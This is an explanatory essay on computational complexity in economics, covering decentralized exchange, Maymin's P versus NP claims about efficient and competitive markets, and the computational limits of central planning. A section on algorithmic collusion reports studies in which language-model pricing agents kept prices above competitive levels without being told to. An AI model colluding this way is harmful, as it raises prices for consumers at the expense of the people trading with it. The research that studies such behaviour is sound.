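A market can be useful without finding the best allocation. People trade when both sides expect to gain, and millions of them can do so at once without anyone seeing the whole economy. Profits and losses move money towards people who have made good decisions, which gives them more influence over later ones. This process resembles local search, a computing method that starts with some solution and makes small improvements until it finds no more.

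Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, compares this picture of a market with Walras's, in which an imaginary auctioneer computes prices for the whole economy before anyone trades. Axtell calls the auctioneer implausible because nobody knows how to find such prices in polynomial time in general. In his alternative, small groups of people meet, trade and separate, and different groups can trade at different prices.

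In a 1999 version of *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell argued that repeated trades between pairs of people lead to a Pareto efficient allocation, and proved that they do so in polynomial time. With A people and N goods, the number of trades required is proportional to A × N². The average number of trades per person therefore depends on the number of goods but not on the number of people, and different pairs can trade at the same time.

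Polynomial time can still be long. With 1,000 goods, N² is a million. If each person had to make about a million trades and made ten a day, the process would take about 274 years. Stodder also argues, in *Complexity Measures and Macroeconomic Stability of Centralized and Decentralized Exchange*, that a central exchange has a far lower worst-case complexity than decentralized trade and may approach Pareto efficiency faster, as long as the volume of trade stays within its computing limits.

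Axtell's result does not contradict the NP-hardness of the allocation problem, because it concerns Pareto efficiency, which is easier to achieve than maximum welfare. Giving everything to one person who always wants more is Pareto efficient and takes no calculation. Axtell's traders do better than this because they can refuse trades that would leave them worse off, but Pareto efficiency does not guarantee them any fraction of the highest possible welfare.

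The order of trades also affects who gains. Suppose Ann has a ticket. She values it at £20, Ben at £100 and Cara at £60. Whenever two people trade, they agree on a price halfway between their values.

| Who meets Ann first | Trades | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Cara's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ann sells to Ben for £60 | £40 | £40 | £0 |
| Cara | Ann sells to Cara for £40, who sells to Ben for £80 | £20 | £20 | £40 |

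Ben ends up with the ticket in both cases, and the total gain is £80. But if Cara meets Ann first, the ticket sells at two different prices and Cara takes half the gain. Ann and Ben share the other £40, although they could have shared the full £80 by dealing directly. Economists say this outcome is not in the core, meaning that some group could have done better by trading only among themselves.

Axtell finds all of these effects in decentralized markets in general: prices differ between trades, wealth shifts, the outcome may not be in the core, and the outcome depends on the path the market took. In this example, the path affects only how much money people have. In a larger economy, people who gain or lose money then buy different things, so the path can also change the final allocation of goods.

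In *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange*, Ghosal and Porter (2010) criticize Axtell for assuming that each group knows enough to calculate its own best deal, and for not explaining how the right people meet. The traders in their own model know much less. In each period two people meet at random, and one proposes a random trade that would make her better off. The other accepts unless it would make him worse off.

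Ghosal and Porter prove that this process settles at an allocation that no two people can improve by trading with each other. Nobody's satisfaction ever falls, and it cannot rise without bound because the supply of goods is limited. If two people could still both gain from a trade, one of them would eventually propose it or something close to it. In simulations with a standard type of smooth preferences, the traders approached an efficient allocation exponentially fast.

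An allocation that no pair can improve may still leave gains for larger groups, but Ghosal and Porter prove that it is Pareto efficient if preferences are smooth and everyone has some of every good. They extend the result to firms, but only if production is convex, which rules out fixed costs like those of the workshop described earlier. The smoothness condition rules out indivisible goods. Local trading is therefore most reliable in economies where the allocation problem is not NP-hard.

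### Whether a stable outcome is a good one

In *The complexity of coordination*, Taghawi-Nejad and Veetil (2017) simulated simple agents interacting on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections and most have only a few. The agents reached an equilibrium in a reasonable time. Taghawi-Nejad and Veetil conclude that the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria does not make them irrelevant to real economies.

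This is evidence against Papadimitriou's expectation that markets will not reach equilibrium, but only for networks and agents like those studied. In some other games, players who take turns improving their own position may need an exponential number of moves before they stop. Reaching an equilibrium quickly also doesn't show that it is a good one. Many games have several equilibria, and finding the one with the highest welfare can be NP-hard even when the players' only difficulty is coordinating their choices.

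In *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek*, Axtell gives examples of bad patterns that emerge from individual decisions. In one example, from a model he built with Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, agents meet at random and bargain over how to divide something. Through a series of accidents, one group can end up with consistently worse deals than another. A theorem guarantees that this will not last forever, but in the simulations it could last a very long time.

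Markets can also settle on a poor allocation when an improvement requires a trade among more than two people. Suppose Ann has a saw and wants a drill, Ben has a drill and wants a ladder, and Cara has a ladder and wants a saw. No two of them can make a swap that helps both, but a three-way swap would give everyone what they want. Money solves this problem, since Ann can buy Ben's drill and Ben can spend the money on Cara's ladder.

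Money helps less when goods are valuable only in combination. Suppose a developer values ten neighbouring plots of land at £3 million together, but at nothing if even one is missing. Each owner values their own plot at £100,000. Buying any one plot loses the developer money unless she gets the other nine, so traders who accept only immediate gains will leave the land as it is. Its total value is then £1 million, a third of what it could be. If the development were worth £100 million, the same trading would achieve only 1% of the possible value, so it does not guarantee any fraction of the best welfare.

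A developer who spots the opportunity can offer all ten owners contracts that take effect only if everyone sells. But she has to know which ten plots to combine. Among 100 plots there are only 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion groups of ten.

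## The claim that prices reflect all information only if P equals NP

The finance professor Philip Maymin has used P versus NP to challenge the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect all available information. Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of the hypothesis. The weak form says that current prices reflect everything a trader could learn from past prices, so nobody can consistently make money by looking for patterns in price charts. The semi-strong form adds all public information, such as company accounts, and the strong form adds inside information.

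*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) cites a survey of finance professors with nearly 650 usable responses. Most agreed that the US stock market is weak-form efficient, and only 8% generally disagreed. Since most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, Maymin argues that one of the two professions must be wrong.

### Maymin's argument

Suppose a share's price has moved n times, each time up or down. Before each move, a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, so there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of positions. For 40 moves, a computer testing a billion sequences a second would need nearly 400 years to test them all. But checking whether one sequence made money takes a single pass through the data, so the search looks like a typical NP problem.

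Maymin points out that this version is too loose, because some sequence of positions always wins every bet in hindsight but doesn't help anyone choose tomorrow's position. A real strategy has to give the same instruction whenever the same circumstances recur. He therefore defines a strategy as a rule for whether to hold the share or stay out, based on the last t price moves. If t is 2, there are four possible patterns and 16 rules. If t is 10, there are 1,024 patterns and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ rules.

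The trader can still find the best rule quickly. For each pattern, the trader adds up the price changes that followed it and holds the share only if the total is positive. Suppose a price moved by £1 at a time, going up, up, down, up, up, down, up, up, up, down, up, up, down.

| Last two moves | Next move up | Next move down | Gain from holding | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 1 | 4 | −£3 | Out |
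| Up, down | 3 | 0 | £3 | Hold |
| Down, up | 3 | 0 | £3 | Hold |
| Down, down | 0 | 0 | £0 | Out |

The trader finds the best rule, which earns £6, without testing all 16. Maymin accepts that a market with only one share could be efficient even if P ≠ NP.

To make the problem hard, Maymin adds more shares and a budget. The trader chooses which combinations of share and pattern to buy. Each combination's cost is the share's price and its value is the later gain, and the total cost must stay within the budget. This is the NP-hard knapsack problem described earlier. Maymin also assumes that traders look further back as the data grows, because with a fixed window the list of patterns would eventually stop growing.

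### Whether finding a pattern is hard

Maymin matches the terms of the two problems but doesn't show how to turn every knapsack problem into a price history, which a proof of NP-hardness requires. The missing step is easy to add with a price history in which, on a single day, every share has a different recent pattern and each share's price and gain equal the cost and value of an item in the knapsack problem.

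The hardness has little to do with information. A trader who knew exactly how much every share would gain tomorrow would still face the same knapsack problem of fitting whole shares into her budget. She could also make money without solving it. One share with a predictable gain is enough to refute weak-form efficiency, and the table method searches for such shares in polynomial time.

This knapsack problem is also fairly easy in practice. A trader who buys in order of gain per pound, and stops at the first share she can't afford, falls short of the best possible gain by less than the gain on that one share. For a fund that buys thousands of shares, this hardly matters. An exact method also exists, and its number of steps is proportional to the number of shares times the budget in pence. With 5,000 shares and £1 million, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about eight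 minutes.

Maymin has therefore not shown that searching for patterns is NP-hard. For the rules he defines, the search takes exponential time only if the trader tests them one by one. Other kinds of pattern could be much harder to find. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a short computer program can produce a series of ups and downs that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. But there is no obvious reason for share prices to contain patterns like that.

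Maymin's conclusion also concerns data that grows without limit, but a century of daily prices contains only about 25,000 moves. If traders looked back over a twentieth of that, as in one of his examples, each pattern would be 1,250 moves long. There are about 10³⁷⁶ such patterns, but fewer than 24,000 of them could have occurred, almost all only once. One occurrence is not evidence that a pattern predicts prices, so traders with real data would run out of evidence long before they had tested every pattern.

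### Whether an efficient market has to check every pattern

A market can be efficient without anyone checking every pattern. If price changes are unpredictable, there are no profitable patterns to find, and the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis is true even if nobody can prove it. Searching matters only if profitable patterns keep appearing and traders have to remove them.

Michael Jensen's definition of efficiency requires traders to search only until further searching would cost more than it earns. Maymin replies that graduate students and hobbyists search for free, so even under this definition they should find everything. But a search that takes 400 years would still cost money, even if the searchers' time is free.

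Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, defines a market as efficient for a particular trader if she can't extract anything useful from the information she has. In his example, a price repeats a ten-day cycle of 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 7. A trader who buys after every fall and sells after every rise does well on most days, but she sells at 6 just before the price reaches 7. As other people copy her, their trades gradually eliminate the profit. The market is then efficient for people who look only at the last move, but someone who has noticed the whole cycle can still make money.

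This definition fits some of what happens in real markets. When Weinberger joined HSBC in 1992, the bank had a trader working full time on small mismatches between three exchange rates. Some months later the bank reassigned him because its systems had become too slow to catch them. Meanwhile, the Medallion fund, run by the quantitative trading firm Renaissance, averaged 39.9% a year after fees between 1989 and 2022, by Weinberger's figures.

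Maymin writes that, whether or not P = NP, "there will be markets that can allocate resources very close to efficiently". But he argues that the few remaining patterns could be very valuable to whoever finds them. This claim is much weaker than the title of his paper suggests, and many believers in efficient markets would accept it.

He also argues that if P = NP, markets will eventually be efficient. Even if the fast algorithm took n¹⁰⁰ steps, he says, exponentially growing computing power would catch up. The argument requires that growth to continue for as long as necessary, and it doesn't establish when markets would become efficient.

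### Using the market to solve a hard problem

Maymin's second argument tries to show that an efficient market could solve any problem in NP. He uses satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Each variable becomes a security. Buying it means "true" and selling it means "false". The formula "(a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d)" becomes two orders:

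1. Buy A, buy B or sell C.
2. Buy A, sell B or buy D.

As soon as one part of an order goes through, the exchange cancels the other parts. The trader offers to deal halfway between the best buying and selling prices, to give others a reason to accept. Maymin argues that if there is a profitable way to fill both orders, an efficient market will find it, and the completed trades will be a solution to the formula.

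But the orders don't force traders to treat a variable consistently. One person could sell B to the trader under the first order while another buys B from her under the second, which would make b both true and false. The market could even fill a pair of orders for "b and not b", a formula that can't be true.

The scheme also requires more than weak-form market efficiency, because prices would have to reflect all past orders as well as past prices. In 2010, exchanges did not offer orders that worked across different securities in this way.

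One reader of Quantum Pontiff's *Efficient markets and P vs. NP*, a blog post about the paper, pointed out that Maymin's reasoning would imply that markets are inefficient even if P = NP. The reader suggested a security that pays an extra dollar if a certain computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Another reader compared Maymin's argument to the fallacy that demand creates supply, since offering a reward for solving a problem doesn't make anyone able to solve it.

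Weinberger thinks Maymin underestimated the difficulty. Traders make a profit only when they close a position, so they have to predict which orders other people will accept. He proves that some of these predictions are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. The proof assumes that brokers' systems can make each order depend on the outcome of the previous one, and arranges the orders so that they carry out a computation. The proof shows that somebody could make trading this hard to predict, but ordinary trading may be much easier to predict.

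### The momentum test

Maymin predicts that unknown patterns should become more profitable as data accumulates, because they become harder to find. He illustrates this with momentum, a strategy that Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described in 1993. A momentum trader buys the 10% of shares that did best over the past six months, bets against the 10% that did worst, and holds both positions for six months. Each data point in the table is one share at the end of one month.

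| Period | Return | Data points by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–1940 | −6.56% | 125,000 |
| 1941–1965 | 3.65% | 459,000 |
| 1965–1989 | 5.10% | 1,753,000 |

Returns rose with the amount of data, but there are only three periods, and much else changed between 1927 and 1989. The last period was also Jegadeesh and Titman's main sample, and they might not have published the strategy if it had failed there. Momentum is also a poor example of a hard-to-find pattern, because it depends on one fact about each share and testing it takes a single sort of the shares each month.

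### Derivatives with hidden flaws

A better argument that hard computation can distort prices comes from Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2009). They studied derivatives whose value depends on bundles of other assets, such as mortgages. Suppose a bank sells 100 of these derivatives, and each mortgage counts towards several of them. If the bank knows which mortgages are bad, it can concentrate them in 20 of the derivatives and sell those at the same price as the rest.

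The buyer can see which mortgages each derivative contains, but not which ones are bad. To detect the trick, she would have to find a group of derivatives with unusually many mortgages in common. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, and no known method reliably finds the right one quickly. According to the summary of this result in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026), buyers with limited computing power can't tell the bad derivatives from the sound ones.

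Arora and his colleagues had to assume that such groups are hard to find in typical cases, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. But this assumption is more plausible here than for share prices, because the seller chooses where to hide the bad mortgages and profits from hiding them well.

### The claim that competition requires P ≠ NP

Maymin's 2026 paper is about collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level. Each colluding firm could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. The threat of a price war can prevent this if firms care enough about future profits, but only if they can tell when someone has cheated. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival cut prices or customers are buying less.

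Maymin argues that detecting cheating on a collusive agreement is NP-hard, as are choosing the best joint prices and the best punishment, while finding a firm's best competitive price is easy. He concludes that firms can sustain collusion if P = NP but not if P ≠ NP. This result and his earlier paper would together imply that no market can be both informationally efficient and competitive. He also expects AI to push markets towards collusion by making cheating easier to detect.

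The theorem is weaker than the paper's title. Maymin shows only that collusion is one possible equilibrium if P = NP. Charging the competitive price in every period would still be another, so competition does not require P ≠ NP. To prove the other direction, he needs an extra assumption (Assumption 6) that no fast algorithm can detect cheating in the market noticeably better than a coin toss. Maymin acknowledges that this is stronger than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case. He argues that it holds for almost all markets, but part of his argument is a conjecture.

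A more basic difficulty is that all prices in the model are public. In the proof that detection is NP-hard, the firms have agreed on a single price that does not depend on demand, so a firm can tell whether a rival cheated by comparing the rival's price with the agreed one. It does not need to solve the hard problem, which is finding a state of demand that would explain everyone's sales.

Maymin also claims that firms can make profitable price cuts that nobody can detect. The argument relies on choosing a price between those that the agreement allows in different states of demand. With a single agreed price, no such price exists, and firms in the model couldn't follow an agreement that varied prices with demand because they can't observe demand. Maymin's argument would be stronger if prices were secret, such as through private discounts to large customers. In 1964, George Stigler similarly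 called secret price-cutting the main difficulty for colluding firms.

Maymin illustrates the model with two firms that each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, it sells a − p + r/2 units on average, where a is 10 when demand is high and 4 when it is low. A firm's profit is highest when p = (a + 1 + r/2)/2, so competing firms each charge (a + 1)/1.5. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a general formula that gives the same result. Firms that maximize their joint profit charge a + 0.5. These figures differ from the ones Maymin prints.

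| | Price, high demand | Price, low demand | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, as printed | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Competition, recalculated | 7.33 | 3.33 | 22.8 |
| Collusion, as printed | 7 | 4 | 22.5 |
| Collusion, recalculated | 10.5 | 4.5 | 25.6 |

Collusion therefore raises profits by about 12%, not 80%. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, but the example has the same problem with public prices. Maymin imagines that one firm charges 5.5 when it should charge either 7 or 4. Its rival can see that 5.5 is neither price, whatever the level of demand.

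### Collusion by algorithms and language models

Pricing software sometimes sets collusive prices, but the evidence gives only limited support to Maymin's explanation. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms run by language models in a simulated market for 200 periods and repeated each setup 20 times. The models could see one another's prices but could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four firms used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted so high that customers left.

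Collusion in these markets did not need much computation or retaliation. The models were the cheapest from each company, and Lee had set their reasoning to the lowest level available. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. When seven standard learning algorithms were paired in every combination, 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices after 10 million periods. Language models that saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. Those that received only summaries of their own results and updated less often moved towards competitive prices.

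This fits Maymin's prediction that more transparent markets make collusion easier. With standard algorithms, however, pairs that learned from each other's prices became competitive sooner, within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000.

Keppo and colleagues used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two agents told to maximize long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 7% if one agent had less data about its rival. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a large model was paired with one less than half its size, the markup was 21%, almost the same as with two equal models. Access to data and the number of sellers mattered far more than model size. Real sellers may also use the same model, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory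 how this could help them collude.

Maymin cites a 2025 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI trading agents learned to coordinate and made prices less efficient. This result counts against his theory, which predicts that AI will make markets more efficient as it makes them more collusive.

Earlier work showed that language models could collude without instructions to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods. Lee reports that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In real markets, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Maymin puts the increase at 9%.

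Sellers can keep prices high without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other chooses the best strategy against that algorithm. Both charge more than the competitive price, even if the second seller's strategy ignores what its rival does and so can't punish it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example of punishment. Its pricing programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Maymin describes this behaviour, but the programs achieved it without solving any NP-hard problem.

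## The case for central planning by computer

Pricing software can coordinate a few sellers in one market. Some economists and computer scientists think software could coordinate a whole economy, with factories following a computed plan instead of responding to market prices.

### The socialist calculation debate

In 1908, the Italian economist Enrico Barone wrote down the equations that a socialist ministry of production would have to solve. According to *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023), he thought they could be solved in principle, but that solving them would take too much time, labour and information in practice.

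Ludwig von Mises raised a different problem in 1920. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells machines or raw materials, so these goods have no market prices. A manager who could save ten tonnes of steel by using fifty more hours of labour could not tell whether the change was worthwhile. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who supports planning, writes in *Mises, Kantorovich and Socialist Economic Calculation* that this argument would be "apparently devastating" to socialism if it held up.

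Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. As *Planned Economies* (2021) describes the scheme, the board would propose prices, ask firms what they would buy and produce at those prices, and adjust them until everything balanced. Friedrich Hayek objected that a board could never collect the knowledge it needed, which is a separate problem from doing the calculations. In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", Lange wrote that electronic computers could solve the equations so quickly that the market's trial and error was out of date. Cwik and Engelhardt point out that he gave no argument for this speed.

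### Kantorovich's linear programme and shadow prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found a way to calculate without market prices. In 1939, while working on a production problem for a plywood trust, he developed an early form of linear programming. A planner who knows what resources are available, how much of each every product uses, and how much each product is worth can use it to choose the outputs with the highest total value.

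Suppose a workshop makes chairs and tables.

| | Planks | Hours of labour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chair | 1 | 2 | £40 |
| One table | 2 | 1 | £50 |
| Available | 100 | 110 | |

The best plan is 40 chairs and 30 tables, which uses up all the planks and hours and is worth £3,100. One more plank would raise the value of the best plan by £20, and one more hour would raise it by £10. These amounts are the resources' shadow prices, which are also the problem's Lagrange multipliers.

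At these shadow prices, the inputs for a chair cost £40 and those for a table cost £50, so no plan can be worth more than the inputs it uses. All the available inputs cost 100 × £20 + 110 × £10, or £3,100. A plan of 40 chairs and 30 tables is worth exactly that much, so no plan can beat it.

Shadow prices also help with new decisions. If somebody suggests making stools worth £25 from one plank and one hour, the manager can see that the inputs cost £30 and reject the idea without recalculating the plan. This answers Mises directly, because nobody has traded the planks or the hours.

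In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the economists around Kantorovich hope planners can set only the prices and let firms decide the rest. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on the novel, replies that no known method finds the prices with less computation than it takes to find the plan itself. The economist John Quiggin agrees in Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012) that finding the prices and finding the plan are mathematical duals, or two sides of the same calculation. Prices may also not be enough to guide firms. At the shadow prices, the workshop breaks even on every chair and every table, so the prices give it no reason to make 40 of one and 30 of the other.

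### How long a national plan would take to compute

Linear programmes are in P, so the P versus NP objection does not apply to them, but they can still take a long time to solve. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, based his estimate of that time on interior-point methods, which reach the best plan by moving through the inside of the set of feasible plans. With n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of steps grows as (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε). If m grows in proportion to n, this is roughly n^3.5.

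The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a linear programme with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second for his estimate. A coat in Smolensk is a different good from an identical coat in Moscow, because somebody has to transport it, so a plan covering 1,000 places has 12 billion variables. Solving time grows with the number of variables to the power of 3.5, and 1,000^3.5 is about 32 billion, so one second becomes about 1,000 years.

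Faster algorithms shorten the computation a great deal. Song and Zhang (2026) note in *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* that solving a linear programme with n variables and about as many constraints takes roughly as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. The best known exponent of n in this running time was about 2.37 when *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) surveyed the field, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026.

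| Exponent | Growth in time with 1,000 times as many variables | Time if 12 million variables take one second |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 32 billion times | 1,000 years |
| 2.37 | 13 million times | 5 months |
| 2.25 | 5.6 million times | 65 days |

However, no planner could use the new algorithm, because its constant factors are enormous. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), which gives an explicit version, calls it "galactic" for this reason.

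All three rows are also poor guides to what real software can do. Taken literally, the n^3.5 formula implies that a desktop doing 100 billion operations a second would need about two million years to solve a problem with 12 million variables, yet commercial software took minutes. The formula has to cover every linear programme of a given size, while real ones are mostly sparse, because each product uses only a few of the possible inputs. If the software's advantage over the formula kept growing with the size of the problem, 1,000 years would be far too pessimistic. Software has also improved quickly. Martin Grötschel, an expert on optimization, estimated that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003.

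Size creates other difficulties. The standard methods repeatedly factorize large matrices, which *Optimization in Theory and Practice* describes as hard even for modern hardware. Newer solvers, such as Google's PDLP, avoid factorization and only multiply matrices by vectors, but they can need many more steps to reach an accurate answer. The plan could also have many more variables. If it covered 1,000 dates as well as 1,000 places, the 65 days in the table would become about a million years.

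A bigger computer would help, but how much depends on how well its processors can divide the work. In the comments on *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, a reader called ajay pointed out that Shalizi had assumed a desktop machine, and estimated that a supercomputer would finish in a week. The speeds ajay gave imply less than a day. Both figures depend on thousands of processors sharing the work perfectly. Shalizi argued in a reply to his critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that large speed-ups from parallel computing require the problem to have a special structure, which he saw no reason to expect in an economy. He also rejected accepting a rougher plan to save time, because the running time depends on the error only through its logarithm, so allowing an error a thousand times larger saves very little.

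Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, counts operations directly instead of starting from a solver's running time. He estimates that a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about six days to handle ten billion variables, with an exponent near 2.37. The new exponent would reduce this to about nine hours, again ignoring the constants. Ova concludes that the number of variables is a weaker argument against planning than the people who popularized that argument believe.

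A dispute about consumer goods shows how much such estimates depend on the choice of problem. In 2013, Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the 500 fastest supercomputers combined would need 10.5 quintillion years to divide 80,000 goods among six billion people to maximize their total satisfaction. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (2021), Allin Cottrell, an economist who often works with Cockshott, replied that Engelhardt had chosen a hopelessly slow method. Cottrell started with equal shares and repeatedly moved each good towards the people who valued an extra unit most. His desktop PC took about a minute for 10,000 goods and 10,000 people, and he estimated that a supercomputer could solve Engelhardt's version in five minutes.

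Cottrell's method assumes that the value of one good never depends on what else a person has. Cwik and Engelhardt let every good affect the value of every other, as a baseball affects the value of a bat. They also raised the number of goods to 373 million, the number listed on Amazon, and calculated that the computation would take 108,529 years on one of the fastest machines of 2023. But most goods don't affect each other's value. If each good affected only 100 others, the same computation would take about 11 days. Cottrell also says that almost all socialists would leave consumer goods to some kind of market, and that existing markets do not maximize total satisfaction either.

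### Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal

Cockshott and Cottrell set out their system in *Towards a New Socialism* in 1993. According to the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, the plan uses hours of work as its unit of account and pays most people in labour vouchers, which they spend on consumer goods at market-clearing prices. In *Information and Economics*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1997) propose basing output targets on these purchases and on democratic decisions about services such as public health.

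Advocates of computer planning regard the market as a slow computer. It can try out a new set of prices and outputs only by moving goods or building factories, which may take months. A planning computer could test many possible economies before anyone moved goods or built factories.

In Cockshott, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, published in 1990, the computer searches for a plan with what he called a Harmony function:

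1. Divide the available inputs among industries at random.
2. Find the input that limits each industry's output, and return any excess of its other inputs to a common pool.
3. Compare each output with its target, with a heavy penalty for shortfalls and a small bonus for surpluses.
4. Move inputs from industries that are doing well against their targets to those that are doing badly, and repeat until the score stops improving much.

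Each round is fast because the computer stores only the inputs each industry uses. Cockshott tested the method on simulated economies and found that running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of industries. A computer doing less than a million operations a second balanced a plan for about 3,700 industries in a little over five minutes. He projected a similar time for 12 million products on a supercomputer of the day. The first version left some resources unused, which he fixed by temporarily raising the targets. On a problem whose correct score was zero, the algorithm scored within 0.01 of zero.

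Shalizi argued that Cockshott had only solved a set of linear equations to find the inputs required for a fixed list of outputs. Fast methods for solving sparse equations, which start with a guess and repeatedly use its error to improve it, have existed since the 19th century. Shalizi wrote that the hard part of planning is deciding what to make and how to make it, which would require a planner to repeat Cockshott's calculation many times.

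This criticism is partly unfair, because Cockshott's algorithm starts with limited stocks and looks for the outputs that come closest to the targets. But Shalizi is right about techniques, since Cockshott says in a footnote that each product has only one method of production and that no industry makes two products at once, as an oil refinery does.

The best way to make something depends on what the inputs are worth. Suppose a factory can make a part with one hour of labour and three units of electricity, or with two hours and one unit. If an hour is worth £20 and a unit of electricity £5, the first method costs £35 and the second £45. If electricity is worth £15 a unit, the costs are £65 and £55, so the second method is better. The value of electricity depends on how every other factory uses it.

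Accounting in hours of work would solve this problem if labour were the only scarce resource. If every unit of electricity took a quarter of an hour of work to produce, the first method would use less labour in total, whatever people wanted to buy. Paul Samuelson proved a general result of this kind in 1951, assuming no economies of scale or joint products. If land or oil is also scarce, or carbon emissions are limited, hours of work are not enough, and the planner needs something like Kantorovich's shadow prices.

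Cockshott's later papers do include a proper optimization problem. He extended the Harmony algorithm to plans covering several years and found that its running time grew much more slowly than that of lp-solve, a free linear programming package. That makes it a promising heuristic for very detailed plans, but lp-solve is slow and easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't guarantee that the algorithm's plans will achieve any particular fraction of the best possible value.

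### Why fixed costs limit planners and markets alike

Kantorovich's method works only if the 10,000th unit of a good uses as many resources as the first. Slightly more general methods also work when later units use more resources, because the problem stays convex. Fixed costs, like the £100 needed to open a workshop in an earlier example, make it non-convex. The solution to a linear programme might also include a third of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which is impossible to operate.

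To rule this out, the planner has to restrict some variables to whole numbers. The problem then becomes NP-hard in general, and the P versus NP objection begins to matter for planning. Economies of scale are common in steel, air travel and software, so the planner can't treat them as exceptions.

Markets face this difficulty too. As earlier sections showed, fixed costs can leave a market with no clearing price, and traders who make small improvements can get stuck at a poor allocation. Shalizi adds that such markets tend towards monopoly. A planner who knew the costs could at least compare opening a factory with leaving it shut, as power grid operators already do with generators. But private firms can also make this comparison, and can cover a fixed cost by charging customers a fee as well as a price per unit.

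### Choosing what to maximize

Even with a perfect algorithm, someone must decide what it should maximise. Kantorovich often assumed a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel, and tried to maximise the number of complete sets. Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the ratio. With 12 million products in 1,000 places, no person could form a considered opinion on every trade-off. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would still have to make millions of detailed choices, which also involve value judgements.

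Cockshott and Cottrell's consumer market deals with part of this problem. Planners can see which goods sell and change the targets without asking anyone to rank 12 million products. Investment, public services and the environment still require political decisions.

A market also has an implicit goal, because it gives more weight to the wants of people with more money. Shalizi argues that this weighting is as much a choice of values as a planner's goal would be, and he objects to it because a rich person's whim may count for more than a poor person's hunger. He favours markets combined with a much more equal distribution of income. The labour-voucher system has some of the same appeal, because differences in spending would mostly reflect differences in hours worked.

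### Firms as planned areas inside markets

Capitalist economies already contain a great deal of planning. Shalizi cites Herbert Simon, who in 1991 imagined a Martian looking at Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green, because most people spend their working lives inside organizations where managers assign tasks.

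Supporters of planning often point to Walmart as evidence that planning works on a large scale. Ova replies that Walmart can compare its plans with prices outside the firm. He cites Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that a firm expands until organizing another task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. *Planned Economies* adds that a firm has a simple goal, profit, and that computing time rises faster than the size of a plan. If computing time grows with size to the power of 2.25, a joint plan for ten equal firms takes about 178 times as long to compute as a plan for one, while ten separate plans take ten times as long. Separate plans miss any gains from coordinating across firms, though market prices recover some of those gains.

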